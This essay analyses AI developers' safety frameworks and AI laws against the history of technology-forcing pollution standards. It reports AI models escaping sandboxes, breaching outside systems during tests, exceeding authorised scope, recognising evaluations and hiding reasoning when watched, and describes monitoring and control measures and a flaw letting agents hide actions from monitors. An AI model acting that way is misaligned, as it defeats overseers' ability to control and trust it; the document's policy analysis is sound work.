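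The difference between the two columns shows how much risk Anthropic might accept. If a Claude model could help a well-funded group design a new biological weapon, the company would have to apply ASL-3 protections, although it thinks safety probably requires something near SL4. The remaining risk is much like the lung disease OSHA expected to persist under its cotton dust limit. OSHA had estimated how many workers would fall ill, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a new biological weapon.

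### Goals that staff think they can meet

The plan relies on a second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic lists dated goals for improving its safeguards. The company wants these to be "ambitious, yet achievable" and calls them public goals, not hard commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs about AI, reviews the roadmap in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aimed to have world-class internal teams for attacking its own safeguards and to have automated the investigation of attacks. By July 2027, it aimed to have improved its security in every area.

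The roadmap resembles a technology-forcing standard because it sets dates for things the company can't yet do. But Anthropic chose goals that its staff thought they could reach. For each proposal, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to take part and whether those people considered it doable. This is close to how OSHA predicts which controls an industry can develop by a deadline. Both methods share a risk, because the people who know most about what is possible will have to do the work, and so have some reason to understate what they can achieve.

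Within six weeks of publishing its first roadmap, Anthropic met two goals by launching its "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how long to keep users' data. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. Neither achievement is much evidence of how ambitious the roadmap is, since starting a research project is far easier than making it succeed.

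If the company misses a goal, it must say so in its next risk report, but it need not delay a model. Karnofsky compares the new approach to a 5-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will provide enough pressure. In his experience, the old policy also worked mainly this way, and staff never gave up every other aim to meet its requirements. He admits that weakening the consequences may still matter.

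Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it could not meet it. This commitment is the new policy's closest equivalent to the rule that stopped the EPA from relaxing the 90% cuts in car exhaust. It is far weaker, because Anthropic can still revise a goal when its understanding of the risks changes, and it can almost always point to some new understanding. But it keeps old roadmaps online, so outsiders can see which goals it dropped and judge the explanation.

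### Deciding whether the benefits justify the risk

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. For each danger, it estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. This part of the policy is closest to cost-benefit analysis, although the policy doesn't require Anthropic to quantify the risks or the benefits. It does not fit a forcing, feasibility-limited or best-performer rule.

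A cost-benefit rule would at least forbid a model whose risks exceed its benefits. One commenter on the new policy noticed that Anthropic promised to write down its conclusion but not to act on it. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make the final decision.

Anthropic may also argue that its model poses little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what other developers' models already pose. Suppose five companies sell models that could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, and the terrorist needs only one. Withdrawing any single model would change almost nothing, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, even though the five together had created the entire danger. The old policy would have required Anthropic to make its own model safe regardless of what other developers did, unless it used the escape clause.

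The new policy adds some checks on this argument. Anthropic promises to say publicly when it thinks a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These steps make it harder for the company to use its rivals as an excuse, but they do not cap the total risk that the companies may create together.

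Anthropic must have outside experts review a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. Karnofsky explains that the company has little experience with such reviews and has struggled to find reviewers without ties to its staff. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot stop a model, whereas in 1973 the National Academy of Sciences could block the suspension of emissions standards for a carmaker.

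### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would do more than its own plan requires. In the first two, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
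| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first promise keeps part of the old policy. While Anthropic is well ahead, it must make its models safe or wait, as under a technology-forcing standard. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the rival that caught up is careless. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, a carmaker could not escape the limit on the grounds that another company was selling dirtier cars.

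The second promise resembles a best-performer standard in that Anthropic bases its level of protection on that of other companies, but it applies only if every relevant competitor is safe. If four rivals have highly capable models and only three protect them well, the fourth's failure releases Anthropic from the duty to match the other three. Under the EPA's minimum standard for toxic air pollution, one plant's failure does not release the others.

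The third promise is also a best-performer rule and may be the most useful, since it applies even without a highly capable model and regardless of how the other rivals behave. If other developers made the same promise, a good safeguard could spread through the industry. Like the EPA's rules, the promise cannot help if nobody has yet invented the safeguard. It also lets Anthropic refuse on grounds of cost, which the EPA's minimum does not allow.

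Mowshowitz points out that the appendix omits the case he thinks most likely, a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards. The appendix does not require Anthropic to hold back in that case. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

All three promises require strong or clear evidence about rivals, which developers rarely have. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what safeguards other companies use, or even what their unreleased models can do. He sees the appendix mainly as a statement of intentions, with fairly little potential for good or harm.

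The first two promises also depend on how Anthropic defines the AI research threshold. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles slowed the field so that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which is a harm-based reason. Even so, AI could be speeding up research a great deal before either promise applies.

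### Was it a promise?

The strongest complaints about version 3.0 concern trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz collects evidence that employees had presented the old policy as binding. After a critic complained that the old policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment to pause whenever safety procedures fell behind. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

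Hubinger answers that he was describing what the policy said at the time, not promising that it would never change. Karnofsky says the company always kept the right to revise the policy, and a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he spent about a year pushing for this revision.

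The replies show that Anthropic didn't break the letter of its policy. They are less convincing about the expectations it created, as Hubinger's answer shows. Those expectations had practical effects. Habryka had long argued that protecting model weights from states was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He says that employees dismissed this and that some people working on AI safety made strategic mistakes because they assumed the weights would be safe from China. An unrealistic standard can therefore do harm before anyone fails to meet it, if people plan as though it will be met.

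Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old promise for its own sake. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to break the old rule. He also promises to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever takes a long and costly pause.

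### Whether flexibility makes the company safer

A commenter called aysja objected on different grounds, arguing that if the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate its models' abilities, the company had shown that it could not be trusted to govern itself. Anthropic responded by removing the pause, which aysja said leaves it free to deploy dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that people in any organisation feel pressure to avoid unwelcome conclusions, and that a stricter rule isn't always safer.

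Both are partly right. Removing the penalty should make Anthropic's reports more honest, but that alone does not reduce the danger they describe. Congress dealt with the EPA's reluctance differently in 1990. It wrote the list of pollutants into law, which took the awkward decision away from the agency but kept the duty to regulate. Anthropic still makes the comparable decision itself, but has dropped the duty that came with it.

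Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic will judge its own "strong argument". A company that badly wants to release a model can usually persuade itself, and he doubts that people who trust Anthropic to judge its own argument would trust Meta or xAI to do the same. The policy also contains no fixed test that a model must pass before release. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should eventually judge developers' arguments. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, says that the company misjudged how far governments would have moved by now, and that the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can check more of them.

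Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. However, they had never thought a pause likely, and the escape clause had already made it conditional. In their view, Anthropic's alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and later use the escape clause. Using the clause would have tempted it to claim that its marginal risk was small. They prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

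They also say that under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Both versions formally depend on what competitors do, but when the company knows little about them, as Karnofsky says is the case, the starting point will usually determine the level of protection.

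Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without risking its position, for example by committing a minimum number of staff to its roadmap goals or requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises and leave out the reports. Anthropic has not lowered the safeguards it already uses, so the downside of the change will appear only if its models become too capable for those safeguards.

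Karnofsky expects the new policy to help with regulation too. In his experience, policymakers care a lot about whether a safeguard would slow the industry down, and they find it much easier to require something that developers already do. He hopes companies will adopt more and more safeguards that don't slow them down, so that laws can then require them. A best-performer standard works this way, and it could bring careless developers up to the level of careful ones. It would not produce protection against state-backed thieves, because no developer has such protection for others to copy.

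## What other frameworks and AI laws require when safeguards fall short

OpenAI still makes a promise much like the one Anthropic gave up in February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to stop developing a sufficiently dangerous model until it has specified what safeguards the model needs. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice, held back one model, and decided that another was dangerous enough for the promise to apply, so its conduct can be compared with its written policy.

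### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It defines a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon would reach the High threshold, while a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one would reach the Critical threshold.

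| Question | OpenAI's answer | Governing words |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the level of protection? | The risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" |
| What if OpenAI can't provide it? | It can't release a High model. It must stop work on a Critical one until it has specified suitable safeguards | "halt further development" |
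| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names, though the board can reverse the decision | Leadership makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks" |
| Can the level fall if rivals do less? | Yes, under certain conditions | OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |

The first answer describes a harm-based standard, but much depends on what "sufficiently" means. OpenAI chooses how to measure how well each safeguard works and what score it must reach. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject its advice or decide without it. The group must also try to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI can choose its passing score after it has seen what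 its safeguards can do, unlike carmakers in the 1970s, who knew that they had to reach 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile.

OpenAI's security requirements for High models are closer to a feasibility-limited standard. OpenAI lists practices that many companies already follow, such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and outside audits, and cites established standards such as ISO 27001. Its requirements for safeguards against misuse and misbehaving models could force technology, because OpenAI acknowledges that many of the possible safeguards need further research. If the existing ones prove too weak for a High model, OpenAI has to improve them or keep the model off the market.

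OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains no safeguards for Critical models. The company had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI therefore writes the standard it must meet to end a halt. A carmaker with the same power in 1970 could have set its own exhaust limit and declared that its cars met it.

The clause on competitors lets OpenAI reduce its own safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer.

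### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since 2024. On its page *Frontier safety*, the company promises plans to ensure that severe risks are mitigated when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. That aim is harm-based, but the framework's security requirements look more modest. According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version raised security against misuse to a new "Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to the second of RAND's five grades.

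Anthropic recommends close to the fourth grade for the industry's most dangerous models. Google DeepMind may have chosen Level 2+ because it is achievable, or because it thinks terrorists and criminals are the main misuse danger. Only the second reason would be based on harm. According to the review, the new governance section is thin, and the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

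Google DeepMind also warned, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that it might not adopt some safeguards unless other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that these safeguards benefit society much less if only one company applies them. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for separating its own plans from its advice to the industry.

In April 2026, Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In the first framework, from February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level, but it promised to protect such a model from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. OSHA applies two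 similar tests, except that it considers what a whole industry can afford, while Meta's wording concerned what was practicable for Meta.

xAI puts more weight on how a model behaves. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) sorts behaviour into three groups: how easily people can abuse the model, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and whether it has skills that could also do harm, such as hacking. The company has used numerical limits as well. In August 2025 it said it would accept a model for release if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions in its tests.

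A number like that makes compliance easier to check, but meeting it doesn't show that the model is safe. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting a forbidden answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A limit based on harm would have to account for how many times an attacker can try before someone notices. Without that calculation, the one-in-20 limit could reflect only what xAI's filters were able to achieve.

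### What stopped work at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By August, OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). More stoppages followed in the autumn.

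| What OpenAI stopped | What fell short | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, for two weeks | Security of research systems and coverage of monitoring | After OpenAI had strengthened and attacked its own defences |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Evidence that the model would behave as intended and that the safeguards worked | On 28 August, after smaller training runs and tests |
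| Training of its most capable models, in September | A configuration error gave a research model limited internet access | On 1 October, after a security overhaul and with no internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters | OpenAI was still citing it in November as a model it had held back |

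Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its best models and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every other run in which a model could use tools. The new system continuously inspects a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

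OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. That is a substantial increase, and the company says the new security requirements have also delayed its research. Other developers can no longer easily claim that monitoring on this scale is impossible, though they could still argue that they can't afford it.

OpenAI's August measures included controls meant to stop a single compromised program from giving a model unauthorised internet access. A few weeks later, a research model got online anyway. The *Fortune* article *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

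To decide whether to restart training, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So OpenAI itself designed the safeguards, tested them and decided they were good enough.

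METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, had also examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of the flaws they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it used, but the reviewers said in October that they had not verified this. Neither group had a veto like the one Congress gave the National Academy of Sciences in 1970.

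### A clause or a choice?

OpenAI does not appear to have stopped because its framework required it to. In August, OpenAI said it had wanted to take the time necessary to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) again described the pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as taking more time to meet its safety standards.

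The framework may still have influenced the decisions. It calls for extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI *expects* to become Critical, which applied to Astra by August. Under the framework, OpenAI also could not release GPT-6.1 Astra if it judged the model's safeguards insufficient. But OpenAI could choose what to stop and for how long.

That discretion let the company respond to a badly configured network without first deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, and let it resume safety research before other work. The drawback is that the company could also end a pause at will. Neither of the two general pauses in training lasted much more than two weeks, although other research stayed suspended for longer. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept a short delay to repair safeguards it knows how to build, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if a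 safeguard needed years of research.

OpenAI has partly avoided that question by using one safeguard to make up for another. In November it said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Isolation serves the same purpose as respirators under OSHA's rules. Containment works less well after training, because employees and customers want models that can do things on real computers. OpenAI says alignment and controls on the wider system become more important then. This could explain why it continued training in isolation but did not release a model that reportedly strayed outside its authorised scope.

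Anthropic made a similar choice on a smaller scale. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, and a faulty test is not one of them, so this decision also looks discretionary.

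### When a model became Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to be placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

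OpenAI set out safeguards for Critical models in the same announcement and began releasing Astra two days later. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. It had also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

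None of this necessarily broke the framework. The halt was meant to last only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and the company had been strengthening its protections since July. On 18 August, when Astra was only suspected of being Critical, OpenAI allowed some training and testing under its strictest security rules but kept a significant amount of other work on the model paused. The prospect of a Critical rating seems to have pushed OpenAI to build safeguards before it announced the rating, as a technology-forcing rule should.

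A less favourable explanation is that OpenAI defined "Critical" protection as whatever it had managed to build by September. The research model's escape later that month supports this a little, because it showed some of OpenAI's isolation was weaker than intended, but a sound standard can also fail through a configuration error. To judge this, an outsider would need to know what protection OpenAI thought a Critical model required before OpenAI knew what it could provide. OpenAI did not specify this in its 2025 framework.

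OpenAI has since proposed a more demanding way to justify training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because AI models can develop new abilities in complex ways. It was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

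### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California makes some of these promises legally binding. The main duties in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer has to explain, among other things, how it defines its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it decides whether they are adequate, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

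Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and equally weak safeguards. The first has promised to halt development in that situation, while the second has promised only to have senior staff review the risks. If both continue development after a review, only the first has broken the law. Both companies therefore have a reason to promise less, because a stronger promise carries more legal risk.

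The first company could also change its framework before it reached the threshold. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public can then see if the developer has weakened its framework, but no regulator has to accept the justification. Under this rule, Anthropic could have replaced its promise to pause as long as it published its reasons.

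The law does more to enforce honesty. A developer can't make materially false or misleading statements about how it is following its framework, and it must report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered. If a delay would cost such a company $50 million, a single fine would be cheaper than waiting, although a public finding that it had lied might do more damage than the fine.

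Companies can also limit which promises they offer to regulators. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its obligations under California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI says this document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements." In a dispute over the promise to halt, OpenAI might argue that it was one of those extra practices. Regulators might answer that a company has to follow any safety framework it publishes. xAI uses one document for both purposes, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which states that it complies with the California law.

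New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the company's own framework allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the amended RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 largely holds developers to frameworks they write themselves.

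These laws make it harder for a company to publish a strict framework and quietly ignore it. But in all three states, the developer largely sets the level of protection. The 1970 Clean Air Act would have worked the same way if Congress had told each carmaker to choose an exhaust limit, publish it and obey it until further notice.

The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to the Associated Press, they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules, but courts cannot enforce the accord.

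### Feasibility and acceptable risk in European law

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. These rules have yet to take full effect. Under Article 9, a provider must design the system to eliminate or reduce identified risks as far as technically feasible, and must control those it cannot eliminate.

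On its own, that clause would be a feasibility-limited standard, and apparently a strict one, since it doesn't mention cost. But under the same article, the provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. The two conditions combine as they did in Judge Bork's vinyl chloride decision. A provider may have to reduce risk below the acceptable level if that is feasible, but it can't use infeasibility as an excuse for failing to reach that level.

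The difference is who decides what is acceptable. Bork gave that decision to the EPA. Under the AI Act, the provider decides first, and for many high-risk systems no outside body has to approve the decision before the system goes on sale. Regulators can challenge it afterwards.

A separate part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale accidents and help with weapons. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

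A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises a "state-of-the-art" approach to managing risk. Under the code, this means the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice, the methods that developers generally accept as the best at the time. The standard is therefore more demanding than a rule based on what leading companies already do. A method that works in research might count before any company has adopted it, though developers don't have to use safeguards that nobody has invented.

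The code's second test is whether the risk is acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria, explains them and includes a margin for error. It can proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly has a section on its "systemic risk acceptance determination".

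The code closes one gap in Anthropic's policy, which doesn't commit the company to act on its own conclusion about a model's risks. As a signatory, Anthropic has agreed not to proceed if it finds the systemic risks unacceptable. It can still decide what counts as acceptable, so a loose definition would let it go ahead.

The European Commission has stronger powers than the American states to dispute such a definition. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission could therefore make a developer meet a stricter level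 than the one the developer chose, but it would first have to show, mostly with evidence from the developer, that the developer's assessment was inadequate.

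## Whether AI safeguards could be forced in the same way

None of these laws requires AI developers to reach, by a set date, a level of protection that nobody can yet provide, as Congress required of carmakers in 1970. Some writers want laws to push safety research in a similar way. Carvão (2024), a former IBM executive and a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that companies will need regulation as an incentive to do the research that could contain catastrophic risks. But AI shares only some of the circumstances that helped the car standards.

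### A result that inspectors can measure

A testing station could measure the pollutants in a car's exhaust. Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, doubt that rules based on results can work for AI yet. They compare the models behind products like ChatGPT to early aircraft, which engineers improved by trial and error, and recommend rules that prescribe particular technology at that stage. They argue that a rule based on results may amount to no regulation at all if nobody agrees on how to measure those results.

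Their main example is the 90% cut in car exhaust. The law limited emissions and left the method to carmakers, and Honda met the 1975 limits without a catalyst, so they are wrong to write that the EPA required catalytic converters in all vehicles. The example suggests that a limit on results can work for an immature technology if inspectors can measure the result.

Regulators mostly can't force AI safeguards in the same way. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), the law professor Daniel Ho, the computer scientist Percy Liang and their co-authors point to a lack of technical consensus on standards and metrics for trustworthy AI, with no clear way to reach one. They advise the government to consider feasibility when it designs rules.

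Safety tests can fail if a model recognises them. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety researchers found OpenAI's Astra model could recognise a test about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after they told it that someone was reading. The researchers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Volkswagen's diesel cars also recognised official tests, but researchers caught them by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. But nobody can safely give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe to see what it does.

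*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an agency that would approve AI models much as aviation regulators approve aircraft. The agency could impose a requirement only if a test for it exists or soon will, and the test must reliably distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Because the test need not exist yet, the agency would have a little room to force the invention of tests.

A numerical limit on risk wouldn't solve the problem either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, often cites nuclear power, where he says European plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. Regulators can't confirm such a figure by watching reactors, because they would need about 30 million reactor-years without a failure to be 95% sure. Engineers instead calculate it from what they know about pumps, valves and other parts, but they have no comparable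 way to calculate how a large AI model will behave.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) would still require quantitative guarantees of safety and control before anyone develops the most dangerous systems. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would lead to disaster, but a page on its website, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, answers no because a proof could rest on mistaken assumptions about the real world. A regulator would therefore have to judge an argument, which leaves far more room for dispute than an emissions reading in grams per mile.

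Individual safeguards are easier to test than a model's overall danger. A hired team can try to steal a model's weights or get past its filters, and either succeed or fail.

### A control to build on, and time to finish it

In 1970, carmakers could start from a crude catalyst with a known weakness. AI developers have similar starting points for some safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and limits on how fast data can leave a company's systems.

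AI developers may have no safeguard they can add to keep highly capable AI under control. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell calls training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and says developers cannot fix it by adding safety afterwards. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he says researchers should build systems that are safe by construction. If he is right, a strict rule would require a different kind of AI, much as the limits on car emissions might have required a switch to Honda's engine. The EPA thought the industry could not make that switch in time.

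The 1970 law gave carmakers about four years, but Anthropic's leaders thought their models might cross the company's higher thresholds within two. A deadline set by calendar date could easily fall after the models become dangerous.

Russell avoids this problem by leaving out the date. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Russell answered that developers should have to meet fixed safety conditions before release. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he describes this as "a barrier across the track". InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his Guardian article, adds his comparison with aircraft, which need a government certificate before entering service. He says he would accept a wait of more than a year if meeting such a requirement took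 that long.

Russell has also told US senators that developers should have to demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe. This harm-based standard would force technology wherever the necessary safeguard did not yet exist. It would also shift the burden of slow progress from the public to the developer. Cars went on polluting until carmakers had to meet the limit, but an AI developer would have to keep its model off the market until the safeguard worked.

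### A regulator that can stop the product

The US government has already blocked an AI model. In a conversation recounted in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell described how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release because of the model's hacking abilities. A couple of weeks later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions.

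That is faster than anything the EPA did to carmakers, but developers can't invest in meeting a standard they haven't seen. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases using "unspecified criteria".

Blocking a new AI model is also less disruptive than blocking every new car. Rodriguez points out that people could go on using today's AI systems even if companies stopped building more powerful ones. This makes the threat to enforce a strict rule more believable, and in the investment model described earlier, a more believable threat gives companies more reason to invest.

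But a ban on sales can come too late for AI. Cars pollute when people drive them, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a thief can steal a model before its release. A rule for AI would also have to cover training, testing and use inside the company.

### When the comparison of errors reverses

In 1973 Judge Leventhal held that wrongly refusing carmakers a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. An unnecessary delay would have meant a year of somewhat dirtier air. For an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, wrongly delaying a safeguard may be the more harmful error.

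Suppose a developer asks for a year's relief from a safeguard that it can't yet build. Call the chance that its model causes a catastrophe in that year *p*, the harm *H*, and the cost of holding the model back *D*. A regulator who compares only expected costs should refuse if

*pH* > *D*

Russell told Gilman that Chernobyl cost roughly $1 trillion in today's terms and COVID $16 trillion. If holding the model back costs $20 billion, even a small chance of harm on that scale justifies refusal. The case is weaker if rivals outside the regulator's reach would create much of the same risk anyway. If they would create 90% of it, refusing prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, so *p* has to be ten times as high to justify refusal.

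| Scale of the catastrophe | Refuse if the chance exceeds, with no outside rivals | Refuse if the chance exceeds, when rivals would create 90% of the risk anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, $1 trillion | 2% | 20% |
| COVID, $16 trillion | 0.125% | 1.25% |

At a 1% chance of a COVID-scale disaster, the regulator should refuse the relief if it controls every developer and grant it if it controls too few. Refusing could increase the danger by giving a more careless rival the lead. If that raised the overall chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it would add $16 billion of expected harm.

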